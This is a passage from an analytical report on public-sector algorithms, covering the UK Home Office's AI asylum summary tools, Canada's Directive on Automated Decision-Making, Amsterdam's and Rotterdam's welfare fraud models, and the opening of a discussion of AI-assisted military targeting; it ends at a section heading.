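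The weights are easy to use because there are only two. A large language model has billions, and none corresponds to a fact such as having a child. If the agency used such a model, it could still find out how a fact affects Ana's result by running her case again with only that fact changed. The Court of Justice suggested a similar explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and Ana would not need to understand the model to follow it. But the agency can do this only if it has kept her data and the version of the model it used.

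### Whether people would game the criteria

The risk that people will manipulate criteria they know is a weak reason to withhold rules like BOSCO's, though governments often cite it. The government had already published these rules in regulations. People who read them and discover that they qualify are using the system as intended, and if an applicant lies about their income, it is still checked against tax records.

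The objection is more convincing for systems that choose whom to investigate. If a tax office announces that it checks every claim above €5,000, it can expect some people to claim just under that amount. Spanish law lists inspection and monitoring among the interests that can justify secrecy. The government invoked this exception for BOSCO, but the Tribunal Supremo rejected it because the lower court had accepted it without giving reasons. A ministry trying to protect a fraud model would have a better case if it could show which criteria people could exploit.

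SyRI was a Dutch system that combined government databases to look for possible welfare fraud. The government kept its risk model secret, partly so that people could not adapt their behaviour to it. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, largely because outsiders could not adequately check how the system worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that total secrecy left too little protection against discrimination.

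Many of the criteria that most need scrutiny are hard to manipulate. A parent in the Netherlands could not change their nationality or the age of their citizen service number to avoid a check, so publishing those indicators would have exposed the discrimination without helping fraudsters much. For criteria that are easier to falsify, such as the number of people registered at an address, an agency could publish the list of factors but show the exact thresholds only to a court or auditor. It could also check some claims with low risk scores at random, so that knowing the criteria would not guarantee that a false claim went through.

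### Whether code explains anything to most people

Few benefit claimants can read source code, and the Court of Justice recognised this when it held that a formula is not an adequate explanation. This is a good reason to give people individual explanations as well, but it does not justify keeping the code secret, because one competent reader can help many people who will never look at it. Most of the widows whom BOSCO wrongly refused, for example, had presumably never read its specification.

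Organisations such as Civio can make technical material easier for the public to understand. Spanish prisons have used a risk table since 1993 to help decide whether inmates may have temporary leave. Civio analysed 250 court decisions about the table and built an online simulator that shows how it works. A prisoner's family would probably learn more from trying different answers in the simulator than from reading the table.

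Legal scholar Boix Palop argues in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) that protecting citizens' rights requires the fullest possible transparency. This is a persuasive standard for what courts and auditors should be able to see. For systems that learn from data, though, even complete access to the code may reveal little. The code describes how the model calculates, but the model's behaviour depends on weights that experts cannot simply read. They would learn more by testing the system on cases with known answers and comparing its errors across groups.

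When an official relies on a chatbot to make a decision, the instructions the official typed may be the most revealing document. In the American humanities case, the judge learned more from Fox's one-line question than she could have from ChatGPT's source code or weights.

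## AI assistance in British asylum and Canadian visa decisions

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, has refused to publish the instructions it gives to an AI tool that summarises asylum interviews. Caseworkers use the summaries when deciding whether someone would face persecution if sent home, so a missing fact could have grave consequences. Britain's legal protections against automated decisions probably don't apply, because the tool does not make the decision. Canada's rules cover even tools that only assist an official, although its Federal Court has shown little interest in the software behind a refusal.

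### What the two tools give a caseworker

A caseworker deciding an asylum claim has to consider what the applicant said at interview and what is known about conditions in their country. Interview transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and the caseworker may not have conducted the interview.

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns a transcript into a short document. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat interface that finds and summarises passages relevant to a caseworker's question from the Home Office's reports on each country. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* states that both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The search tool reached all caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026.

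The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots, which ran between May and December 2024. Caseworkers with an AI summary took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript than a comparison group, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. Caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office chose units that were available rather than representative.

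Technical specialists read every summary before caseworkers could use it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This check protected applicants in the pilot, but it makes the other results harder to apply to ordinary use. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions, but tested only summaries that had passed the check. The 23-minute figure also excludes the specialists' time.

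Reviewers measured quality by examining a sample of decisions from each group. They upheld a similar proportion in both and did not attribute any of the failures to the tool. The evaluation does not give the sample size. Caseworkers said in interviews that the summaries had not influenced their decisions, but people are often poor judges of what has influenced them.

The 23% of users who were not fully confident in the summaries, a figure critics often quote, were about six caseworkers in a survey of only 26. The 5% who lacked confidence in the search tool's accuracy were about two people out of 39.

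A more useful complaint from the pilot was that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple, so a caseworker who doubts a sentence has to search the transcript for its source. If the summary omits something, such as a threat the applicant mentioned once on page 31, nothing in the summary prompts the caseworker to look for it.

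### The legal opinion of March 2026

The Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, commissioned three barristers to assess the tools. Their opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, identifies several duties that the Home Office may be breaching.

| Duty | Why the barristers see a risk |
|---|---|
| To make reasonable inquiries before adopting a tool | The Home Office has published no objective measure of the search tool's accuracy and has done only limited tests for bias |
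| To consider all relevant evidence | A caseworker may rely on a summary that omits an important fact |
| To avoid material errors of fact | A false statement in a summary may become a reason for refusal |
| To follow a fair procedure | Applicants do not know about the tools and cannot see what they write |
| To handle personal data accurately and openly | Applicants cannot correct a summary of their own interview |
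| To consider the effects on equality | The Home Office has not published its equality assessments |
| To assess rigorously whether someone faces torture or inhuman treatment if removed | Errors may go uncorrected without strong safeguards, including appeals |

The barristers' firmest view is that fairness gives applicants a right to be told that AI is being used in their case and how, and to receive the text it generates. Applicants can already obtain the transcript and recording of their interview. But a summary also involves a judgment about which parts matter, and the applicant is well placed to notice if it leaves out something important. The argument is weaker for the search tool, which summarises government reports rather than the applicant's own words.

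The opinion also relies on data protection law, which gives people rights to see information about themselves and to have mistakes corrected. An exemption allows the government to restrict these rights if using them would prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it would apply here. An accurate summary of an asylum interview is unlikely to help anyone evade the immigration rules.

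On most other points the opinion refers to risks rather than breaches. It accepts that no problem would arise if a caseworker used a summary as an aid but still properly considered the whole transcript. The headline of Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* is therefore broader than the opinion, which uses "likely to be unlawful" for the failure to tell applicants. The opinion is also advice to a campaigning client, not a court ruling.

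The barristers question whether the summary tool needs to write new text. An index could, for example, list the paragraphs in which an applicant describes being tortured. It could still miss a paragraph, but it would send the caseworker to the applicant's own words.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office's main answer is that caseworkers must still read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. Alex Norris, the responsible minister, stated this in *Asylum* (2026), one of several written answers he gave parliament under that title. Quality checks assess whether caseworkers considered every document submitted. If caseworkers do read everything, this largely answers the objection that they might miss relevant evidence.

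The barristers doubt that the tool can save much time if caseworkers read everything. The Home Office has a partial answer, because users in the pilot said the summary refreshed their memory and told them what the claim was about. Caseworkers who already know the outline of a claim can read the full transcript faster. But they may also skim it, and the pilot did not measure how carefully they read.

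The Home Office has not accepted that it should tell claimants about its use of AI. Norris said that it gives them no details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this. In effect, the Home Office treats the AI summary like a caseworker's private notes, although a caseworker who takes notes has at least read the passages they describe.

The two sides also disagree about the government's *AI Playbook*, guidance published in February 2025 that tells officials to be open about AI and keep meaningful human control. Norris said that the Home Office follows government guidance on AI but that the pilots predated the *Playbook*. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by the Open Rights Group and the university SOAS, treats Norris's statement as confirmation that the ministry did not follow the *Playbook* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), though Norris did not say that. Both tools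 reached all caseworkers after the *Playbook* appeared, so the date of the pilots does not explain what the ministry did before the wider launch.

### When human involvement is "meaningful"

Britain kept a version of the GDPR, known as the UK GDPR, after leaving the EU. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils by the law firm Shoosmiths, explains that Article 22 of the UK GDPR lets people subject to a solely automated decision ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. These rights do not apply if a human was genuinely involved in the decision.

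The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 put the test for this into legislation, in a new Article 22A: a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. One factor in judging whether involvement is meaningful is how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Under older European guidance, which British lawyers still consult, the involvement must be more than a token gesture and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

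The Act lets ministers make regulations, with parliament's approval, specifying that certain kinds of human involvement do or do not count as meaningful. The government could therefore help decide whether its own systems fall under the stricter rules.

The Act also relaxes the limits on fully automated decisions, but mostly keeps them for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as religion, political opinions, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. An asylum claim will usually involve at least one of these, so a fully automated refusal would still face strict conditions. A decision is not fully automated if a caseworker reads the evidence and writes it, so the conditions would become relevant only if caseworkers were approving whatever the summary suggested.

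The EU Court of Justice has ruled that calculating a score can count as an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it, but British courts do not have to follow that ruling. An AI summary of an asylum interview would be a difficult case even under the EU rule, because a summary does not have to recommend an outcome.

Shoosmiths cites an Austrian case that suggests what counts as genuine involvement. The court considered whether advisers were trained to make independent assessments, routinely examined the results, kept records and discussed the outcome with the person affected. Asylum caseworkers could meet several of these conditions, but they cannot discuss the AI summary with an applicant who doesn't know it exists.

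Other parts of data protection law apply regardless of how much a human is involved in the decision. When a public body processes personal data to perform a public task, people can object, and the body must stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. In practice, asylum applicants can hardly use this right when nobody has told them about the tool.

### The transparency standard

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what British public bodies must enter in the transparency register. Each entry has a short description for the public and a more technical section on the model, data, human oversight and risks. The body that uses the tool writes the entry itself.

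The Open Rights Group opinion found only one Home Office tool in the register in February 2026, a system that routes visitor visa applications by their likely complexity. In December 2025, the ministry refused a freedom of information request asking whether it would add the asylum tools, saying that answering this and several other questions would take too much work. Neither asylum tool was in the register in October 2026, according to the Open Rights Group.

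A caseworker would seem to have little reason to want a summary of a 50-page interview if it had no significant influence on their work. This weakens any argument the Home Office might make that the tools do not significantly influence decisions and so do not need an entry. The science ministry, DSIT, registered its consultation tool, Consult, although it too leaves the decision to people.

The standard is mandatory for ministries under government policy, not an Act of Parliament, so a refused applicant would struggle to win a case simply by showing that the register had no entry. The barristers think the *Playbook* as a whole is probably not directly enforceable either, but they think judges could use it when deciding what fairness and reasonableness require.

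### What parliamentary questions and information requests revealed

Because there is no register entry, outsiders have had to ask for information piece by piece. In a 2025 response quoted in the legal opinion, the Home Office confirmed that it had not told applicants about the summary tool during the pilot and would not tell them after the launch. It refused to disclose the tool's prompt, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse.

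This argument is stronger for some prompts than for others. If applicants knew which details the tool was checking for, a few might add them to a false story. But a prompt for only a neutral summary would reveal little, and a court or inspector could examine it in confidence.

The Home Office also declined to give Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, the summary tool's equality assessment, as Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports. Norris later told parliament that officials were updating the equality assessments for both tools and would publish them "in due course". The Open Rights Group has obtained only redacted copies of the data protection assessments.

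Appeals against refusals to release information did not always succeed. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputed information requests, allowed the ministry to withhold information about how it had evaluated the pilots. The Commissioner accepted the exemptions for policy development and for information provided in confidence.

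Between March and August 2026, the MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer tabled eleven written questions about the tools. According to one answer, caseworkers had no standard operating procedure for the search tool, although Norris said they had received comprehensive training. Two answers given on 28 April contradicted each other. According to one, the summary tool had become operational the day before, but in the other Norris said that it "has not yet been operationalised".

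The most important disclosure was how the summary tool performed after its launch. Between April and July 2026, the Home Office's own experts checked 203 summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of them, or 22%, failed. At a second stage, the experts examined 56 summaries and failed 30, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

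Some summaries may have failed at both stages. If all 30 second-stage failures were among the original 45, the overall failure rate was 22%. If none were, it was 37% (75 of 203). Both figures are well above the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is uncertain because the Home Office has not explained what counts as a failure. The experts may have been stricter than the specialists in the pilot, and some failures may have been minor.

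The Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only about 0.3% of the summaries. The percentage is less worrying than it sounds, because the 203 summaries are enough to estimate the first-stage failure rate to within about six percentage points if the ministry chose them at random. But they are too few to show whether the tool is worse for people from particular countries. Checking a sample also does not correct the other summaries, so those applicants depend on the caseworker to notice a mistake.

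Less is known about the search tool. In April, Norris told parliament that experts were still testing it and that caseworkers could report errors to a dedicated inbox. By August, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had ended. Caseworkers can report only the errors they notice, so the inbox would not capture errors that mislead them.

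The tools have not obviously made the asylum system faster. The Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the difficulty of the cases could all have contributed, so these figures do not show that the tools slowed decisions. Given these figures, though, the minutes saved in the pilot are not enough to show that the system has improved.

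An official inspection could settle some of these questions. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration asked the Open Rights Group for more information while planning next year's inspections. The inspector had found in 2025 that one tool's effectiveness and reliability "were varied". The Home Office replied that it regularly monitors both tools, and it has promised to publish updated evaluations.

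### Canada's directive and its four impact levels

The barristers suggest that the Home Office could use AI to identify asylum claims that should clearly be accepted, and cite Canada as a country that uses AI this way. The Canadian example concerns visas, not asylum. Canada's immigration department uses a model trained on past decisions to sort visitor visa applications. The model can approve simple applications on eligibility, but an officer still checks for problems such as a criminal record. Officers assess the remaining applications themselves, and the model cannot refuse anyone.

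The model falls under Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration, introduced the directive in 2019 and has since revised it several times. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" an official's judgment, so a tool that only helps an official can still be covered. This avoids the British argument about whether a human was meaningfully involved.

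Before using a system, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. Some questions cover risk factors, such as how the decision affects people's rights, how easily it can be reversed and what data the system uses. Others cover safeguards, such as consultation and testing for bias. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, each covering a quarter of the scale.

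| Level | Expected effects | Who may decide | Explanation of a refusal | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, easily reversed | The system alone | General information about common results | None required |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | The system alone | On request | At least one expert source |
| III | High, difficult to reverse | A human must make the final decision | Provided with the refusal | At least one expert source |
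| IV | Very high, irreversible | A human must make the final decision | Provided with the refusal | At least two expert sources |

Good safeguards can lower a system's level. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for safeguards, it deducts 15% from the system's risk score. A system with a risk score of 54% would normally be at Level III, but the deduction would lower it to 45.9%, or Level II. The department would then no longer need a human to make the final decision. The deduction rewards careful departments, but it also gives departments a reason to grade their own safeguards generously.

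The Canadian immigration department rated its visitor visa model at Level II. An asylum tool like the Home Office's would probably rank higher, since returning someone to a country where they face persecution can be irreversible. The Canadian directive would have required the Home Office to publish an assessment before the launch, but it would not have given applicants a right to correct their summaries.

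### Chinook and the Federal Court

People still disagree about which tools the directive covers. In 2018 Canada's immigration department introduced Chinook, Excel-based software that displays information from many visa applications in a spreadsheet. Officers can work through the rows without opening each file in the main database, and Chinook can supply standard wording for a refusal. The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and does not make or recommend decisions. Even if it is simple automation, it raises the same concern as the asylum summaries, because it changes what officials see before they decide.

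Applicants refused a temporary visa generally have no right of appeal, so they have to ask the Federal Court for permission to seek judicial review. The court asks whether the decision was reasonable, which depends largely on whether the officer's reasons make sense in light of the evidence.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant who wanted a work permit to start a business argued that his refusal was unfair and unreasonable because the officer had used Chinook. The government won. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. The immigration department says Chinook does not use AI. Brown held that the court had to decide whether the result was reasonable, whether or not AI was used, and wrote that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

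A judge can apply this approach without understanding the software. But an officer who overlooked an important document could still issue a plausible refusal in standard wording, and the applicant would struggle to prove this. The department did not routinely keep the Chinook spreadsheets, so an officer's working notes could disappear unless the officer copied them into the main database.

Applicants have a better chance when the officer's reasons are poor. In *Patel v. Canada* (2020), the Federal Court overturned the refusal of a study permit because the officer had not properly responded to the applicant's evidence. The use of software was not the deciding issue. The court accepted that visa officers have heavy workloads and can give short reasons, but those reasons must still address the facts of the case. An applicant who wins on this ground usually gets a new decision from a different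 officer, who can use the same software.

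## How testing before use ended Amsterdam's welfare fraud model

Amsterdam has disclosed far more about its welfare model, Smart Check, than the Home Office has about its asylum tools. The city built Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. It tested the model on past applications, corrected a bias against migrants, and then piloted it on new applications in 2023. The pilot went badly, and the city cancelled the project before putting the model into regular use.

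The most complete account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. The officials who designed Smart Check knew about the national childcare benefits scandal and wanted to show that a city could use a welfare fraud model fairly.

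### How Smart Check scored applications

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. According to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

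The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of the applications it flagged. Officials projected that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The model, Smart Check, learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies, facts such as a postcode that can indirectly reveal someone's ethnicity. Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see which facts raised a score, information that Dutch childcare benefit officials never had.

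*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after the model flagged an application. One enforcement officer checked whether the application deserved investigation, a second investigated it, and someone from the income department made the final decision. Staff also received training and instructions to guard against automation bias.

These safeguards could not fix the training data. More than half of the past cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could have learned caseworkers' prejudices along with their expertise.

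### Who approved the model and who objected

The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, did not. Officials presented the plan to the Council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more, but did not persuade its members. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The Council considered the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

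The city reduced the number of inputs and dropped age in response to the Council's feedback, but it went ahead with the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole Council would have supported the idea because there was "too much emotion" about the benefit system. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, credits the Council with "valuable input". That is a fair description of the Council's effect on the model's inputs, but it doesn't reflect the Council's wish to end the project.

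Elected councillors had even less influence. They first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development, and did not get a vote on it.

### How a model can be fair on one measure and unfair on another

A flag is wrongful if the application has no problem that warrants investigation. To compare two groups, an auditor has to turn the number of wrongful flags into a rate, and there are several ways to do so. In this invented example, the model catches 60% of the real problems in each group:

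| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants with a real problem | 20 | 40 |
| Correct flags | 12 | 24 |
| Wrongful flags | 12 | 12 |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all applicants | 12% | 12% |
| Wrongful flags as a share of applicants with no problem | 12 of 80 (15%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Wrongful flags as a share of all flags | 12 of 24 (50%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The first rate is the same for both groups. The second is worse for group B, where an applicant with nothing wrong is more likely to face an investigation. The third is worse for group A, where half of the flags are mistakes.

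Removing three wrongful flags from group B would make the second rate 15% for both groups. But the third rate for group B would then fall to 27%, further from group A's 50%. The conflict arises because real problems are more common in group B, so a better programmer could not simply remove it.

Smart Check's first version had this conflict. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants. Among applicants with no problem, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (39.6%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.3%).

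Amsterdam chose to equalise wrongful flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the share of flags that were wrong measured the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. The choice was reasonable but political, and the elected councillors had no part in it.

### The tests and the pilot

The city first ran the model in May 2022, on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

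The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. If someone with a non-Western nationality had a real problem, the case counted for less, and if they had none, it counted for more. For Western nationalities, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between problems and facts associated with a migrant background. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

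Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city for almost two years, was not reassured. He wrote to officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Lighthouse Reports later found a similar problem with full-time parents. The model was already more likely to wrongly flag them than other people, and the reweighting widened the gap. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently.

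The pilot took place in spring and summer 2023, although published accounts differ on the exact months. The model assessed almost 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Smart Check flagged more people than the old process had but was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

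The model was trained on data in which problems were much more common than in real applications, so its threshold for flagging was probably too low, which would explain the extra flags. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the total. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. A difference that large would arise about one time in ten even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men.

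De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was ending the pilot.

### Whether the caseworkers were any fairer

Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen applications, although its own analysis had found that the caseworkers were biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, finds this hard to accept. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials when nobody has systematically tried to correct the officials' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

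Amsterdam had used everything in the "responsible-AI tool kit", but De Zwart thinks it still pursued a fundamentally bad idea, because past data cannot show how a particular person will behave. He would prefer an algorithm that looked for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agrees that the caseworkers discriminate. She says the Council had always said so, and she did not want a computer to discriminate too.

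Chen's objection is sound when an agency rejects a model without measuring its staff's decisions. The evidence on bias alone does not show that Amsterdam's final model was worse than its caseworkers, since both were harder on women and Dutch nationals. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The stronger reason to stop was that Smart Check had not delivered its main benefit. It would have sent more people to investigators without finding problems in a noticeably larger share of cases.

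The pilot lasted a few months and tested one fairly simple model with a badly set threshold, so it does not prove that every such model must fail. A more capable model might predict the labels better, but if caseworkers cannot agree on what counts as "investigation-worthy", it would do so partly by copying their inconsistencies.

### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam used a similar model for about four years, starting in 2017. The model scored the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year officials called in about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The consultancy Accenture helped build the first version, and the city took over development in 2018.

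Rotterdam chose its model's inputs much less carefully than Amsterdam did. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes 315 inputs, including age, gender, Dutch language skills and the length of a person's last relationship. Of these, 54 were caseworkers' personal impressions. The software recorded any text in a comment field as a 1, so praise and criticism had the same effect on the score.

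Rotterdam's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, examined the city's model in its April 2021 report *gekleurde technologie*. It found that nobody had clear responsibility for the model's fairness and that outsiders could not trace how the city had made ethical choices. Recipients could not tell what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The auditors also warned that an input linked to low literacy might bias the results. More generally, Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. The city accepted all six recommendations.

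Within days, the trade union federation FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) used the report to urge the city council to halt the profiling. Rotterdam finished the last investigations based on the model during 2021 and then selected recipients for investigation at random. But late that year, at the council's request, it started work on a replacement model. The city's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023) explains that the new model would learn only from people whom officials had selected at random, which would keep the bias of earlier selection methods out of the training data.

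Journalists obtained the old model while the city was developing the new one. Lighthouse Reports had sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam agreed to share its code. Rotterdam also handed over the working model when faced with possible court action. For privacy reasons, it refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but it accidentally included the underlying records in the web page containing the charts.

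Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the tests. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, one with everyone listed as a man and one with everyone listed as a woman, and compared the scores. The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag people listed as women. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch were more than twice as likely as people with good Dutch to be flagged. Being young raised the score more than any other factor, yet the training data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

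Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection, so an outside expert's description of it as "essentially random guessing" seems too harsh. Officials found some irregularity in about 21% of randomly chosen recipients, so a 50% improvement would mean finding one in roughly 32% of the people the model selected. About two-thirds of those selected would still have had no irregularity.

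The journalists could show whom Rotterdam's model flagged, but not whom it flagged wrongly, because the city would not disclose the results of past investigations. In a reply to councillors, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), the city argued that its re-examinations were periodic conversations rather than fraud investigations. The officials who conducted them did not know how the city had selected each person, which is a good safeguard against automation bias. But the city acknowledged in its own data protection assessment that a re-examination has a considerable impact on the recipient.

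Rotterdam had paused work on the replacement by late June 2023, nearly four months after the journalists published their findings, and later abandoned it. Lighthouse Reports' *Suspicion Machines* presents this as a result of the series. In the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, the city says it could not rule out bias from inputs related to origin, such as language skills. Both explanations may be true, since the journalists had demonstrated that problem. The data protection regulator was also asking questions that summer.

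### Why outside experts had influence

Rotterdam's auditors had enough access to identify poor management and a suspicious input. The journalists had the model itself, so they could measure how much such inputs affected its output. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) considers such access exceptional for outsiders, partly because Rotterdam released data by accident.

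Amsterdam found a more dependable way to share sensitive data. Lighthouse Reports designed tests, and the city ran them on real applicants' records and gave the journalists only the totals. This let them compare wrongful flags across groups, which they could not do in Rotterdam. The journalists had to trust the city, which could have supplied false figures. They saw no sign that it did, but the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

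For the people the models scored, the timing of a review mattered more than the reviewers' access. Auditors and journalists examined Rotterdam's model only after it had selected thousands of recipients. Amsterdam's own tests exposed the problems with its model, Smart Check, before the city used it regularly, and the journalists' analysis appeared only in 2025. Outside reviewers had approved Smart Check without predicting the result, and the Participation Council, which had warned of discrimination, had no power to stop the pilot.

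Groot Wassink could cancel the project without much loss. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's work, and caseworkers could resume the screening. By contrast, Australia's government had counted on large savings from Robodebt. Groot Wassink also expected scrutiny, and later told the council that other parties would "rightly" have criticised him if he had continued with a biased algorithm. The city had already given Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documentation, so it would have struggled to hide a bad result.

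The public register is a less reliable source. Amsterdam's entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still says that it treats most groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff. The pilot supported neither claim. The English version of Rotterdam's entry says that the city's model did not process age, although the city's internal evaluations had found age to be by far the most important input.

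## Checks on AI-assisted targeting in war

Amsterdam's officials had months to test Smart Check and could cancel it before using it regularly. But when armed forces use AI to choose targets, a mistake can kill people within hours, and the government usually keeps the evidence secret. Military lawyers still review targets, but courts rarely examine a strike, and legislators depend heavily on what the armed forces tell them.

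### How a target reaches a commander

The US Defense Intelligence Agency maintains a database of thousands of potential targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its information up to date. AI can combine such records with sensor data and intelligence reports far faster than analysts can. For its 2026 war with Iran, the US used the Maven Smart System, a planning tool made by Palantir that runs partly on Anthropic's language model, Claude. Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a *Washington Post* report republished by *The Philadelphia Inquirer*.

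Legal advisers then review each nominated target, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, makes the final decision on whether to approve it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who directed the campaign as head of US Central Command, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

That assurance does not show how carefully the humans check. By 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, the US had hit 5,500 targets, an average of more than 450 a day. Three people familiar with the vetting process told the *Post* that older targets may not have been rechecked. Lawyers also work largely from the intelligence in the file, so if it describes a school as an arms factory, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve an attack on a school.

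### What the law of war requires

Attackers must distinguish fighters and military sites from civilians and civilian buildings, and when in doubt they must presume that a person is a civilian. The rule of proportionality forbids a strike if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take all feasible precautions, including checking that a target is what they think it is.

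A mistaken identification also undermines the proportionality judgement. Suppose a commander expects a strike on a senior militant to kill two bystanders and decides that the military advantage justifies their deaths. If an AI system misidentified a civilian as the militant, the strike kills three civilians and brings no military advantage.

A strike based on wrong intelligence is not automatically unlawful, because the law judges commanders on the information available to them beforehand. But commanders cannot plead ignorance of something a feasible check would have revealed. Much of the legal argument about AI in targeting is therefore about how much checking was feasible.

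### Why courts seldom review a strike

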